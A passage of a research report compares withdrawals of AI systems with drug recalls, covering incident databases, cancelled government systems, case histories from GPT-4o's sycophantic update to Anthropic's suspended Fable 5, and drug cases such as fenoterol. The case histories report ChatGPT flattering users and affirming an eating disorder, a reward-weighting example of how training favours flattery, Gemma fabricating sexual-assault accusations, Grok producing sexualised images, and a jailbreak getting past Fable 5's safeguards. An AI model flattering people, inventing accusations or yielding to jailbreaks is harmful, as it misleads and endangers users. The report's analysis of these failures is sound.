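Their first source was the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field that records the owner's response for 13 words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal". They found 143 entries and discarded 52, mostly because no AI system was involved or because the owner had only updated the system or brought it back. Of the remaining 91 systems, owners had abandoned 77 (85 per cent) after deployment.

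They also surveyed people who commission, build or monitor AI systems, recruiting them through professional networks. The 28 usable responses described 12 projects that an organisation had abandoned and five that the respondent thought it should have abandoned. The table shows how often each kind of reason came up, and a case can have several.

| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
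|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or privacy | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
| Feedback from users, the public or experts | 45 (49%) | 8 (47%) |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 (41%) | 1 (6%) |
| Technical problems in development | 23 (25%) | 14 (82%) |
| Organisational causes, such as changed priorities | 10 (11%) | 9 (53%) |
| Too little money, time or expertise | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |

These figures come from the paper's comparison table. The paper's text gives different counts for four of the database rows: 48 for feedback, 38 for legal concerns, 26 for technical problems and 3 for organisational causes. The difference matters most for organisational causes, but these are uncommon in the database by either count.

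The survey is small, but the gap between 89 and 18 per cent is too wide to be chance. Much of the gap probably comes from the kinds of system each source contains. The repository records controversies, so it is unlikely to list a system unless somebody has objected to it. Most of the surveyed projects stopped before they had users who could be harmed. Only one of the 12 abandoned projects had reached deployment, a chatbot that helped people apply for public assistance. It was also one of the three cases with ethical concerns, here misinformation and overreliance. The respondent also cited low take-up in a pilot, changed priorities, a slow timetable and the lack of a clear measure of success.

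That chatbot shows how a public account could be accurate but incomplete. If it had made the news, journalists would probably have reported the misinformation and might never have heard about the changed priorities. The contrast between the two sources suggests that public records miss internal reasons. But nobody compared an insider's account with a public one for the same system, so the contrast doesn't show that any company misreported its reasons, as some drug companies appear to have done.

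Some reasons for abandonment may be missing because researchers overlooked them. For *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), one researcher coded 43 disputes over AI systems and two others checked the work. The checkers disagreed with the first researcher about 12 cases, mainly because they had found news reports, rulings or court documents that the first researcher had missed. In Chappidi and Singh's study, the lead researcher reviewed the database cases, relying on each entry's summary and the coverage it linked to.

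### Alpaca

A withdrawal can be hard to attribute to a single reason. Stanford University put a demonstration of its language model Alpaca online in March 2023 and took it down the same month. Critics had objected that the model produced misinformation, while a university spokesperson cited the cost of running it.

Chappidi and Singh write that the spokesperson mentioned only costs, but The Register, the news site whose report they cite, quoted the spokesperson as also giving a safety reason, the inadequacy of the model's content filters.

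The two reasons are compatible, because the misinformation problem may have made the cost harder to justify. The free demonstration earned nothing, and better filters would have made it more expensive to run. Alpaca would fall in the smallest row of the table if it were coded only by cost, and in the largest if it were coded only by its critics' objections. Chappidi and Singh conclude from the case that organisations may respond more readily to arguments about cost than to ethical ones, even when a system has known ethical problems.

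### Cancelled government systems

Governments often leave more documents than companies do, including audits, court rulings and official reviews. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) uses such records to study 61 systems that governments paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The researchers, from Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, examined 12 of them in depth and interviewed 23 people, including officials, lawyers and campaigners.

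Only 31 of the 61 cases involved systems that had been in full use. Agencies dropped three systems during development and nine after a pilot. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, which some of the police forces may never have used. A count of withdrawals should therefore start with the 31 systems that had been in full use.

| Factor in the decision | Systems (of 61) |
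|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

Doubts about whether a system worked were the most common factor in one study, but in Chappidi and Singh's database technical problems came well behind ethical concerns. This may be because official documents record internal doubts that news reports leave out. The two studies also define their categories differently. A fraud detector that accuses innocent people, for example, is both inaccurate and unfair, so researchers could reasonably put it in either category.

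The 19 cases counted as legal action include nine city council votes to ban facial recognition or predictive policing. Of the ten legal challenges, eight succeeded, one was still undecided, and in the other the agency gave up the system before a judge could review it. The high success rate may partly reflect lawyers choosing strong cases.

Two of the systems studied in depth stayed in use for years despite criticism. Australia's automated debt scheme, known as Robodebt, wrongly told thousands of people that they had been overpaid benefits and left them to prove otherwise. The government ran it for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. In Michigan, a state agency used a system called MiDAS for two years to accuse people of unemployment fraud, and some of those wrongly accused went bankrupt or lost their homes. The state stopped the automated assessments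 after pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit.

The Australian and Michigan governments had a financial motive that Oregon's child-welfare department lacked, since their systems existed to recover money. That may explain why press coverage had so much less effect on them, although the Cardiff researchers did not test this. A manufacturer has a similar motive to delay recalling a product that still sells. In both cases, the people harmed had little money to challenge the governments' decisions.

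Some governments abandoned AI systems without a scandal. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested PRECOBS, a crime prediction system, and commissioned an independent review, which informed its decision not to continue.

Only three of the 61 cancellations involved a supplier withdrawing its own product. One of these suppliers was Clearview AI, which told Canada's privacy authorities in 2020, during their investigation, that it would stop offering its facial recognition service there. Public agencies made most of the other decisions, and an agency can end only its own use of a product. Johnson and colleagues point out that suppliers often avoid legal responsibility too. When a court ruled against Arkansas's home-care algorithm, the state had to pay the US$460,000 settlement to three plaintiffs, and the developer paid nothing.

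### Larger and newer collections

Pi and colleagues drew partly on Johnson's 40 cases, so their study does not independently confirm the earlier findings. They started with 87 candidate cases and kept 43 in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an AI system's owner or regulator. Owners often denied responsibility, played down the harm, kept the system's workings secret or made small concessions to buy time. Even successful campaigns often won only partial changes, or changes that owners later reversed. A regulator's order may also achieve little when the regulator cannot enforce it. Clearview AI did not comply with fines under European data protection law, and it had no offices or assets in the European Union that authorities could seize.

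A far larger collection has less of this kind of detail. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 entries from three incident databases and used a language model to extract the responses that news articles reported. They found responses in about 6,900 entries and sorted these responses into 32 types. A second model compared 375 of the extracted statements with the original articles and judged 87 per cent faithful.

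One of the response types that Popchanovska and colleagues use covers withdrawing or disabling a system, but its total isn't a count of withdrawals. The type also includes milder changes, such as OpenAI altering how ChatGPT answers questions about personal problems and adding reminders to take breaks. An incident that appears in more than one database can count more than once. The researchers did not check whether owners carried out the responses they announced.

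The most serious limitation for studying withdrawals is that the study uses a single article for each incident, usually the first one linked to it, and withdrawals tend to come later. If the first article about Oregon's tool was the Associated Press report, the entry would not show that the state dropped the tool two weeks afterwards. Relying on early articles may also help explain why only about 1 per cent of the study's roughly 24,000 labels record a denial, while Pi and colleagues found denials to be a common tactic. Owners often have little to deny until an accusation is published. Pi and colleagues also chose cases in which someone was confronting the owner, which makes denials more likely.

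All three databases depend on the press, so they rarely record engineering fixes, retraining or internal decisions to limit a product. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) adds that the AI Incident Database covers almost only English-language reports, and that a few prolific contributors, many of them its own editors, supply much of its content. One contributor told the researchers about searching for more articles on an incident until new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out.

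The database's editors tried to fill the gap by tagging official responses from the organisations involved. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and found tagged responses for only 48. Most of these were reactions from victims, politicians or other outsiders, or company replies to journalists or regulators. Only five were official statements volunteered by a developer or deployer, including Microsoft's blog post about its chatbot Tay. The organisations promised to learn from what had happened, but none explained what it had learned or would do differently.

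## Case histories of withdrawn chatbots and generative AI features

Incident databases rarely record when a product launched or who decided to withdraw it, but company statements and news reports give both details for a few famous products. Six such cases date from 2025 and 2026: an update to ChatGPT, an image feature at Meta, the image editor in Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, Google's model Gemma, teenagers' access to the companion app Character.AI, and two Anthropic models that the US government forced offline.

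Tay and Galactica were well-known earlier cases. Users got Tay to post racist messages, and Microsoft apologized, blaming a coordinated attack on a weakness it had overlooked. Meta took down Galactica's public demonstration but left the model's files available to researchers.

A case counts only if the public could use the product before it was withdrawn. Meta came close to qualifying again in June 2026, when *Wired* reported that the Meta AI app, which people had downloaded onto more than 50 million devices, contained hidden code for NameTag, a system for recognising faces through the company's smart glasses. *Meta Removes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses, Is Mad About it* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Meta removed the code from the next day's version. Meta had never switched NameTag on, and it said it had made no final decision about the feature, so it may be too early to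 call NameTag abandoned.

AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public in September 2026. There was therefore no public service to withdraw, and the same is true of OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. Within days, users were posting examples of ChatGPT praising almost any idea they put to it. AI experts and former executives joined in, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). On 27 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in a post that the last couple of updates had made the model too flattering.

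Some of the replies were dangerous as well as irritating. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, credited to Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the flattery to how the company trained the April update. ChatGPT's models are trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed the handling of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they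 weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Changing the weights alone can produce this effect. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings carry 10 per cent of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.54. If they carry 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64, and the model learns to flatter. The order reverses at 37.5 per cent, so a developer who raises the weight in small steps may see nothing wrong until a step crosses that point.

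OpenAI ran four main kinds of checks before launch, including an A/B test, which compares a small group of users on the new version with everyone else.

| Check | What it measured | Outcome for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and chat | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether a malicious user could get harmful help, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
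| Expert testing | Whether the model seemed right to experienced staff who talked to it at length | Some found it slightly "off", and some worried about its tone and style |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had no check specifically for flattery. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet used in launch decisions. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped to cause the fault, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on it.

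That left the expert testers' unease as the only warning. OpenAI chose the good scores over the impression of some of its staff, which it later described as "the wrong call". This was probably less obvious at the time than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI has not disclosed how often its testers feel uneasy about a version that turns out fine. If they have doubts about half of all updates, always heeding them would have stopped this one along with many harmless ones.

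OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and decided by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid destabilising the service. The full rollback followed the milder correction within a day, whereas troglitazone was withdrawn more than two years after the first American warning. The exposure was still large. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

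In its first statement, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed the fault on paying too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called that statement "relatively thin", but Willison (2025) welcomed the fuller account that followed on 2 May, comparing it to a good report on a service outage. In the second account, OpenAI disclosed that it had decided to launch despite the testers' doubts. Few of the drug makers' statements that Lexchin collected include such admissions. But the account is still OpenAI's description of its own conduct, and nobody outside the company has the data to work out how much each training change contributed to the fault.

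OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It would add tests for flattery to its pre-launch checks, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. It would also announce subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not done so in April because it expected users to notice little difference.

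The rollback probably restored a model that was still somewhat sycophantic. Altman's remark covered more than one update, and OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a general tendency of models that pursue human approval. It followed a New York Times article about people who had spiralled after long exchanges with a chatbot, a slower and more private harm than the absurd praise that had filled social media in April. GPT-4o stayed in use until OpenAI removed it, brought it back and eventually retired it.

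### Features removed or restricted after an outcry

Meta's case was the quickest of those that began with public complaints. On 7 July 2026 the company launched Muse Image, an image generator in its Meta AI assistant. One function let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and include that person's likeness in a generated picture (Axios, *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, 2026). Public accounts could be used this way by default, and people who objected had to change their settings. The actor Hannah Einbinder urged Instagram users to turn the function off, and on 9 July the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, told its members to opt out.

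Meta removed the function the next day, citing "feedback that this feature missed the mark" without mentioning consent or harm (Meta, 2026). The union was blunter about the danger, pointing to digital replicas made without the subject's agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). Meta acted on a complaint about what the function made easy, without anyone having to show that a particular picture had injured someone.

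Accounts differ on whether the removal was final. Reuters reported in The Straits Times that Meta was discontinuing the function. Lacsina, in *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*, reported that Meta had told the news site TechCrunch it was pausing the function to refine it and had not decided whether to bring it back. Muse Image itself remained, and Meta kept preparing it for advertisers.

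Grok's image editor did more documented damage, and its owners were slower to act. In late December 2025, on a date that accounts put between the 24th and the 29th, the social network X made it easy for users to alter any posted picture with Grok, which belongs to Musk's company xAI. Users immediately asked for pictures of real women, and in some cases children, in little or no clothing. By 2 January 2026, India's technology ministry had ordered X to deal with the problem and French ministers had referred the matter to prosecutors.

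On 9 January X limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia then temporarily blocked Grok. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on the network to put real people into revealing clothes. The image tool remained available in a restricted form. Some weeks later, Reuters journalists who tested Grok still got sexualised pictures of people after telling it that those people did not consent.

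The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also ran the ChatGPT audit, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, or roughly 270,000 for each day that X waited. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 out of 4.6 million images. Its estimate that 23,000 of the images appeared to show children rests on about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could put it off by a fifth in either direction. The total is still far larger than any count of harm available for the other cases.

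The news site 404 Media had reported in May 2025 that Grok would edit posted photographs on request to show women in underwear, but the report went unanswered. The December launch made this existing fault easier to exploit, so counting from May gives a delay of eight months instead of about two weeks.

In October 2025, Google removed its Gemma family of open-weight models from AI Studio, its website for developers, where anyone could try them, but the models remained in use. On 22 October, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google, partly over false accusations of sexual assault that the lawsuit attributed to Gemma. On 31 October, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, published a letter to Google's chief executive about a similar false accusation, which Gemma had produced when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape.

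Google took Gemma off AI Studio within hours. It said that people who were not developers had been asking the model factual questions, a use it had never intended, and did not mention the senator's letter. The stated reason may well have been true, since a small model meant for building software is a poor source of facts about living people, but the timing suggests that the letter prompted the decision. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and everyone who had downloaded the files still had them, so the withdrawal only removed the easiest way for the public to encounter the fault.

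### Character.AI and open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented personalities, opened to the public in September 2022. On 22 October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's death by suicide that February. The conversations were private and the boy had not complained, so parents could not have seen such a danger in screenshots on social media.

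Character.AI first tried measures milder than withdrawal, as American regulators did with troglitazone. It showed users a suicide helpline when certain phrases came up, introduced a separate model for minors in December 2024, and later offered parents reports on their children's use. More families sued in 2025. In September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, demanded information from seven companies, including Character.AI, about how their chatbots affect children. On 28 October two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

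The next day Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day at first, then less. It cited news reports and questions from regulators, and acknowledged that open-ended chat might affect teenagers even if its filters worked perfectly. This admits more than removing a faulty function would, because it implies that better filters might not have been enough. Adults kept open-ended chat, while minors got guided stories and other features instead. The company gave no date for restoring it to minors.

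A company can withdraw a product from one age group only if it can tell which users are in that group. Character.AI had relied on the ages users gave, and by that measure fewer than a tenth were minors. It promised to add checks that estimate age from behaviour, along with outside verification services. Teenagers who had lied about their age were the hardest to remove, and nobody outside the company knows how many there were.

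In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle Garcia's lawsuit and several others, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot had caused the death. The documented reason for the withdrawal is pressure from parents, legislators and regulators, but the harm that prompted this pressure remains an allegation.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

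In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was apparently the first time anyone other than the maker had taken a leading AI model off the market after release. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, knew of no earlier case in which Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline. Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share the same underlying system, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

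Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak for Fable 5 (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards) and told Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and spoke to the treasury secretary the same day. Jassy also stressed that the hacking abilities of other companies' models were a concern. On 12 June the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models within 90 minutes, and then imposed export controls.

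The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Some specialists who support export controls found the order puzzling because it also shut out allies, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

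The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the decision the same day. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it argued that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It warned that holding every developer to the same standard would essentially halt the release of leading models. The most worrying result was code showing how to exploit one vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that in further tests, every model the company tried could reproduce that code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

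If those tests are right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers already had. However, the results come from the company that the order hurt, and the government has not published its own assessment. Officials may also have worried less about this jailbreak than about what a better one could unlock, since the underlying model was the same as Mythos 5. That argument holds even if the first demonstration was not dangerous, but it would apply equally to any powerful model with imperfect safeguards, which is Anthropic's objection.

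The documented reason is also open to doubt because the two sides were already in conflict. An earlier dispute over a Pentagon contract had deepened hostility to Anthropic among the administration's technology officials, according to Nolan. The available evidence can't show whether another company would have received the same 90 minutes.

Anthropic got its models back on the market by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) also reported. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after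 it ended. In this report's terms the withdrawal was a suspension, although Stan and Anthropic both called it a recall.

### Days from launch to decision

The table dates each case from the launch of the withdrawn version or function. Where the day complaints began is unknown, it uses the first day a prominent person is known to have spoken out and marks the resulting intervals as limits.

| Case | Launch | First dated alarm | Decision | Days, launch to alarm | Days, alarm to decision | Days, launch to decision |
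|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 3 at most | 1 at least | 4 |
| Character.AI, minors' open-ended chat | 16 September 2022 | 22 October 2024 | 29 October 2025 | 767 | 372 | 1,139 |
| Gemma in AI Studio | 12 March 2025 | 22 October 2025 | 31 October 2025 | 224 | 9 | 233 |
| Grok image editing on X | 24 December 2025 | By 2 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 | 9 at most | 7 at least | 16 |
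| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | By 11 June 2026, in private | 12 June 2026 | 2 at most | 1 at least | 3 |
| Instagram tagging in Meta AI | 7 July 2026 | By 9 July 2026 | 10 July 2026 | 2 at most | 1 at least | 3 |

Several of these dates are judgment calls. Gemma's launch date is that of Gemma 3, the current generation in 2025, because neither Google nor the senator made clear which version was at fault. If the senator's letter counts as the first alarm, the nine days shrink to a few hours. Using the latest launch date reduces Grok's total to 11 days. After deciding to close the chats, Character.AI took another 27 days to close them completely.

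News reports are unreliable for intervals of a few days. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, wrote that Meta's tool lasted a week, but by Meta's own dates it lasted three days. Nolan wrote that the order against Anthropic came four days after launch, but it came after three.

The median delay in the table is 10 days, and the average is 233. For withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the median is 10 years. Part of that gap is due to right truncation, since most of the products in the table are too new to have had a long delay. Selection probably widens it, because a feature that fails spectacularly in its first week is more newsworthy than one that does modest harm for two years.

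In the table's four fast cases, outsiders could see the problem almost at once, from shared screenshots or a simple test. Gemma's false accusations surfaced only when somebody asked about a particular person, and Character.AI's alleged harm built up in private over months. This difference in visibility seems the most likely explanation for the difference in the first interval. It explains less of the second, since Character.AI took another year after the first lawsuit, even though the allegation was public by then.

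Character.AI may have waited longer because withdrawal cost it more. Meta lost a function that was three days old, and OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o, but Character.AI had to turn away established users from its main product. The recall model of Mao, Dong and Lee would predict a longer wait where withdrawal costs more. But causation was also harder to establish at Character.AI than in the other cases, and one company's case isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

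Outsiders raised the first dated alarm in all six cases: users, a union, government ministers, an activist, a bereaved mother and a partner company's researchers. But OpenAI was watching internal signals that same weekend, and the table would omit any fault that a company found first and repaired quietly.

Even the well-known withdrawals were poorly documented. Meta disclosed that it had dropped its Instagram tagging tool in a paragraph added to the launch announcement, without a separate notice, according to PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool, preps Muse Image for advertisers*. OpenAI wrote so little about the April update in its release notes that, without the public complaints, few users could have known there was anything to roll back.

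## What happens after a withdrawal

Ending the supply of a harmful product does not guarantee that fewer people get hurt. Some users switch to an equally dangerous substitute, some keep the units they already own, and some products return to the market. The simplest check is to compare the rate of harm before and after the withdrawal, but other things often change at the same time. Onakpoya and colleagues cite two products, the asthma drug fenoterol and the food supplement L-tryptophan, whose removal was followed by a marked fall in harm. The evidence is much clearer for L-tryptophan.

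### Fenoterol and asthma deaths in New Zealand

Fenoterol, an inhaled drug that opens the airways, reached New Zealand in 1976. Asthma deaths began to climb at about the same time, and for more than a decade the country had the highest asthma death rate in the world. In April 1989 researchers in Wellington published a case-control study in the *Lancet*. According to EpiMonitor's *Asthma Drug Controversy Climaxes With Government Decision to Restrict Use*, the study found that patients prescribed fenoterol had 1.55 times the risk of dying from asthma. A second study, of 57 deaths and 227 comparison patients, found 1.99 times the risk overall and nearly 10 times the risk for patients with the most severe asthma.

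Pearce, Beasley and colleagues (1995) reported in *End of the New Zealand asthma mortality epidemic* that the asthma death rate fell by half after the first study appeared and stayed low from 1990 to 1992. They concluded that fenoterol was probably the main cause of the epidemic. Some of them had been in the group that first accused the drug, so their conclusion was not independent.

Onakpoya and colleagues describe fenoterol as "removed from the market", but New Zealand only restricted it. The health minister announced the restriction in December 1989, to take effect on 1 August 1990, and by then deaths had already dropped. If fenoterol was to blame, the drop was mostly due to the warnings. In 1989 the Department of Health had told doctors by letter to have "cogent arguments" for choosing fenoterol over other drugs. Its maker, Boehringer Ingelheim, sent doctors its own letter with reviewers'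 criticisms of the study. Newspapers covered the dispute for months, which may have done more to change prescribing than either letter.

One rival explanation is that doctors may have given fenoterol to their sickest patients, who were more likely to die whatever they took. *A Case-control Study of Asthma Death and Life-threatening Attack*, a later Japanese study, describes researchers as still divided over whether fenoterol is linked to deaths after accounting for severity. The other main explanation is that treatment improved. Garrett, Kolbe and colleagues (1995), in *Major reduction in asthma morbidity and continued reduction in asthma mortality*, pointed out that asthma illness fell after 1989 as well as deaths. They credited the growing use of inhaled steroids, which calm the inflammation behind asthma, and new treatment advice that was widely publicized in 1989 and 1990.

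Pearce and colleagues replied to some of this. Sales of inhaled drugs of fenoterol's type rose slightly in 1989 and 1990 while deaths were falling, so patients seem to have switched to similar drugs and survived. They also argued that neither unemployment nor a shortage of steroid prescriptions fitted the timing of the epidemic. This argument is more convincing for the start of the epidemic than for its end, because the warnings and the new treatment advice arrived together.

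The fall in deaths seems too large for fenoterol alone to explain. If every patient at risk had used it and it multiplied the risk of death by 1.55, 100 of every 155 deaths would have happened anyway, so ending its use would have cut deaths by 35 per cent. If it multiplied the risk by 1.99, the cut would have been 50 per cent, which matches the observed fall. But many patients used other inhalers, so the cut would have been smaller in either case. Either the studies underestimated the risk, which is possible because prescription records are a rough guide to what people inhale, or steroids also saved some of the lives.

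### L-tryptophan

Americans took L-tryptophan, an amino acid sold as a food supplement, for insomnia, premenstrual symptoms and depression. In autumn 1989, doctors in New Mexico noticed a new illness among people who used it, with disabling muscle pain and a very high count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. They called it eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome. The FDA began a recall that November, on the 17th according to Pink Sheet's *L-tryptophan recall* and on the 21st according to Auerbach and Falk's *Eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome* (1991). The recall first covered products that supplied 100 milligrams or more a day, and the following March the FDA extended it to almost all other L-tryptophan products.

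Auerbach and Falk, of the US Centers for Disease Control, reported 1,541 cases of eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome and 28 deaths by 7 December 1990. Only eight of these patients had fallen ill after 31 January 1990, the last in May. The epidemic had also begun abruptly. According to *Eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome. Results of national surveillance* (1990), 91 per cent of patients dated their first symptoms to May 1989 or later.

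The FDA knew of 287 cases when the recall began and 1,411 four months later, because doctors were still recognising and reporting patients who had fallen ill earlier. The recall would have looked like a failure to anyone counting reports instead of illnesses. As with rofecoxib, the number of reports after the withdrawal mostly reflected how much attention the product was getting.

The drop in new cases is better evidence than the fall in asthma deaths because the illness was very rare without the product, whereas people die of asthma whatever inhaler they use. But Daniels, Hudson and Horwitz (1995) objected that the link with L-tryptophan rested on two small studies with serious flaws, and that the cause remained unknown. Once newspapers had linked the supplement to the illness, for example, doctors were more likely to diagnose it in people who took the supplement. That could have inflated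 the share of patients found to have used L-tryptophan, which was 97 per cent. This bias explains the near-disappearance of new cases less well, since doctors were watching for the syndrome by 1990.

The number of cases the recall prevented is harder to estimate. Investigators traced the epidemic to batches that a single manufacturer had made over six months in late 1988 and early 1989. Most of the illness would have stopped without a recall once customers had used up those batches. The recall shortened the epidemic by however long the remaining stock would have lasted.

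Most of the harms that people attribute to chatbots also happen without them, just as asthma deaths happen without fenoterol, so a comparison group would be needed to show that a withdrawal caused a fall in those harms. An unusual fault with a known start date, such as robotaxis passing stopped school buses after a particular software release, is closer to the L-tryptophan case. For such a fault, a plain count before and after the repair is much more informative.

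### Substitution

People who lose a product usually still have the need it met, as when McNeil Pharmaceutical withdrew the painkiller zomepirac. McNeil had launched the drug in the United States as Zomax in November 1980. It caused severe allergic reactions, and doctors published the first report of one in April 1981. In April 1982 McNeil warned 200,000 doctors by letter, and a week later it began a ten-week sales campaign for the drug. On 3 March 1983 a television station in Syracuse, New York, linked five deaths to zomepirac. McNeil recalled it the next day and made the withdrawal permanent in 1985.

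*Examining Product Risk in Context* (Ross-Degnan, Soumerai and colleagues, 1993) used claims from New Jersey's public insurance programme for people on low incomes to see what doctors prescribed instead of zomepirac after its withdrawal. The study compared 260 primary care doctors who had often prescribed zomepirac with 308 who had prescribed only other anti-inflammatory painkillers. The second group had no zomepirac to replace, so their prescribing showed the general trend. Before the withdrawal, zomepirac had made up a steady 11 per cent of the first group's painkiller prescriptions, and McNeil's 1982 letter had not visibly changed that share.

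| What replaced zomepirac | Change against the comparison doctors, in percentage points of all painkiller prescriptions | Known danger |
|---|---|---|
| Other anti-inflammatory painkillers | +6.8 | By one estimate, 500 to 1,000 times less likely to cause a severe allergic reaction |
| Propoxyphene, an opioid | +2.1 | Many overdose deaths; may relieve pain no better than aspirin |
| Painkillers containing barbiturates, which are sedatives | +2.7 | Abuse and dosing errors |

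Safer drugs took about 62 per cent of zomepirac's share (the paper's text gives "over two thirds"), but a sizeable part went to drugs with dangers of their own. The barbiturate figure is partly due to the comparison doctors, who cut back on barbiturates at the time while the former zomepirac prescribers did not. The researchers counted prescriptions, not injuries, and had no data on painkillers bought without a prescription. They showed that a withdrawal can push patients towards risky substitutes, but not that it hurt anyone.

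Whether a withdrawal does more good than harm depends on what users do instead. Suppose 100,000 people take drug A, which seriously injures 40 of them a year. After its withdrawal, 10,000 take nothing and the rest switch to either drug B, which injures 10 in 100,000 a year, or drug C, which injures 90 in 100,000.

| Former users' choice | Users, case 1 | Injuries, case 1 | Users, case 2 | Injuries, case 2 |
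|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug B | 60,000 | 6 | 45,000 | 4.5 |
| Drug C | 30,000 | 27 | 45,000 | 40.5 |
| Nothing | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 33 | 100,000 | 45 |

In case 1 the withdrawal prevents 7 injuries a year, although drug A was causing 40. In case 2 it adds 5 injuries a year. The two effects cancel out when about 39,000 people choose drug C. A full comparison would also include the pain of the 10,000 people who go untreated.

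Britain's withdrawal of co-proxamol was much more encouraging. The drug combined paracetamol with dextropropoxyphene, the same opioid that some New Jersey doctors had turned to after zomepirac was withdrawn. People often used it in suicides, because an overdose could kill quickly. In January 2005 Britain's medicines regulator announced that it would phase the drug out by the end of 2007. Doctors were to start no new patients on it and to move existing ones to alternatives.

 

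During the three-year phase-out of the painkiller co-proxamol, prescriptions were 59 per cent lower than in 1998 to 2004, and suicide deaths involving the drug were 62 per cent lower, according to *Use of analgesics in intentional drug overdose presentations to hospital*.

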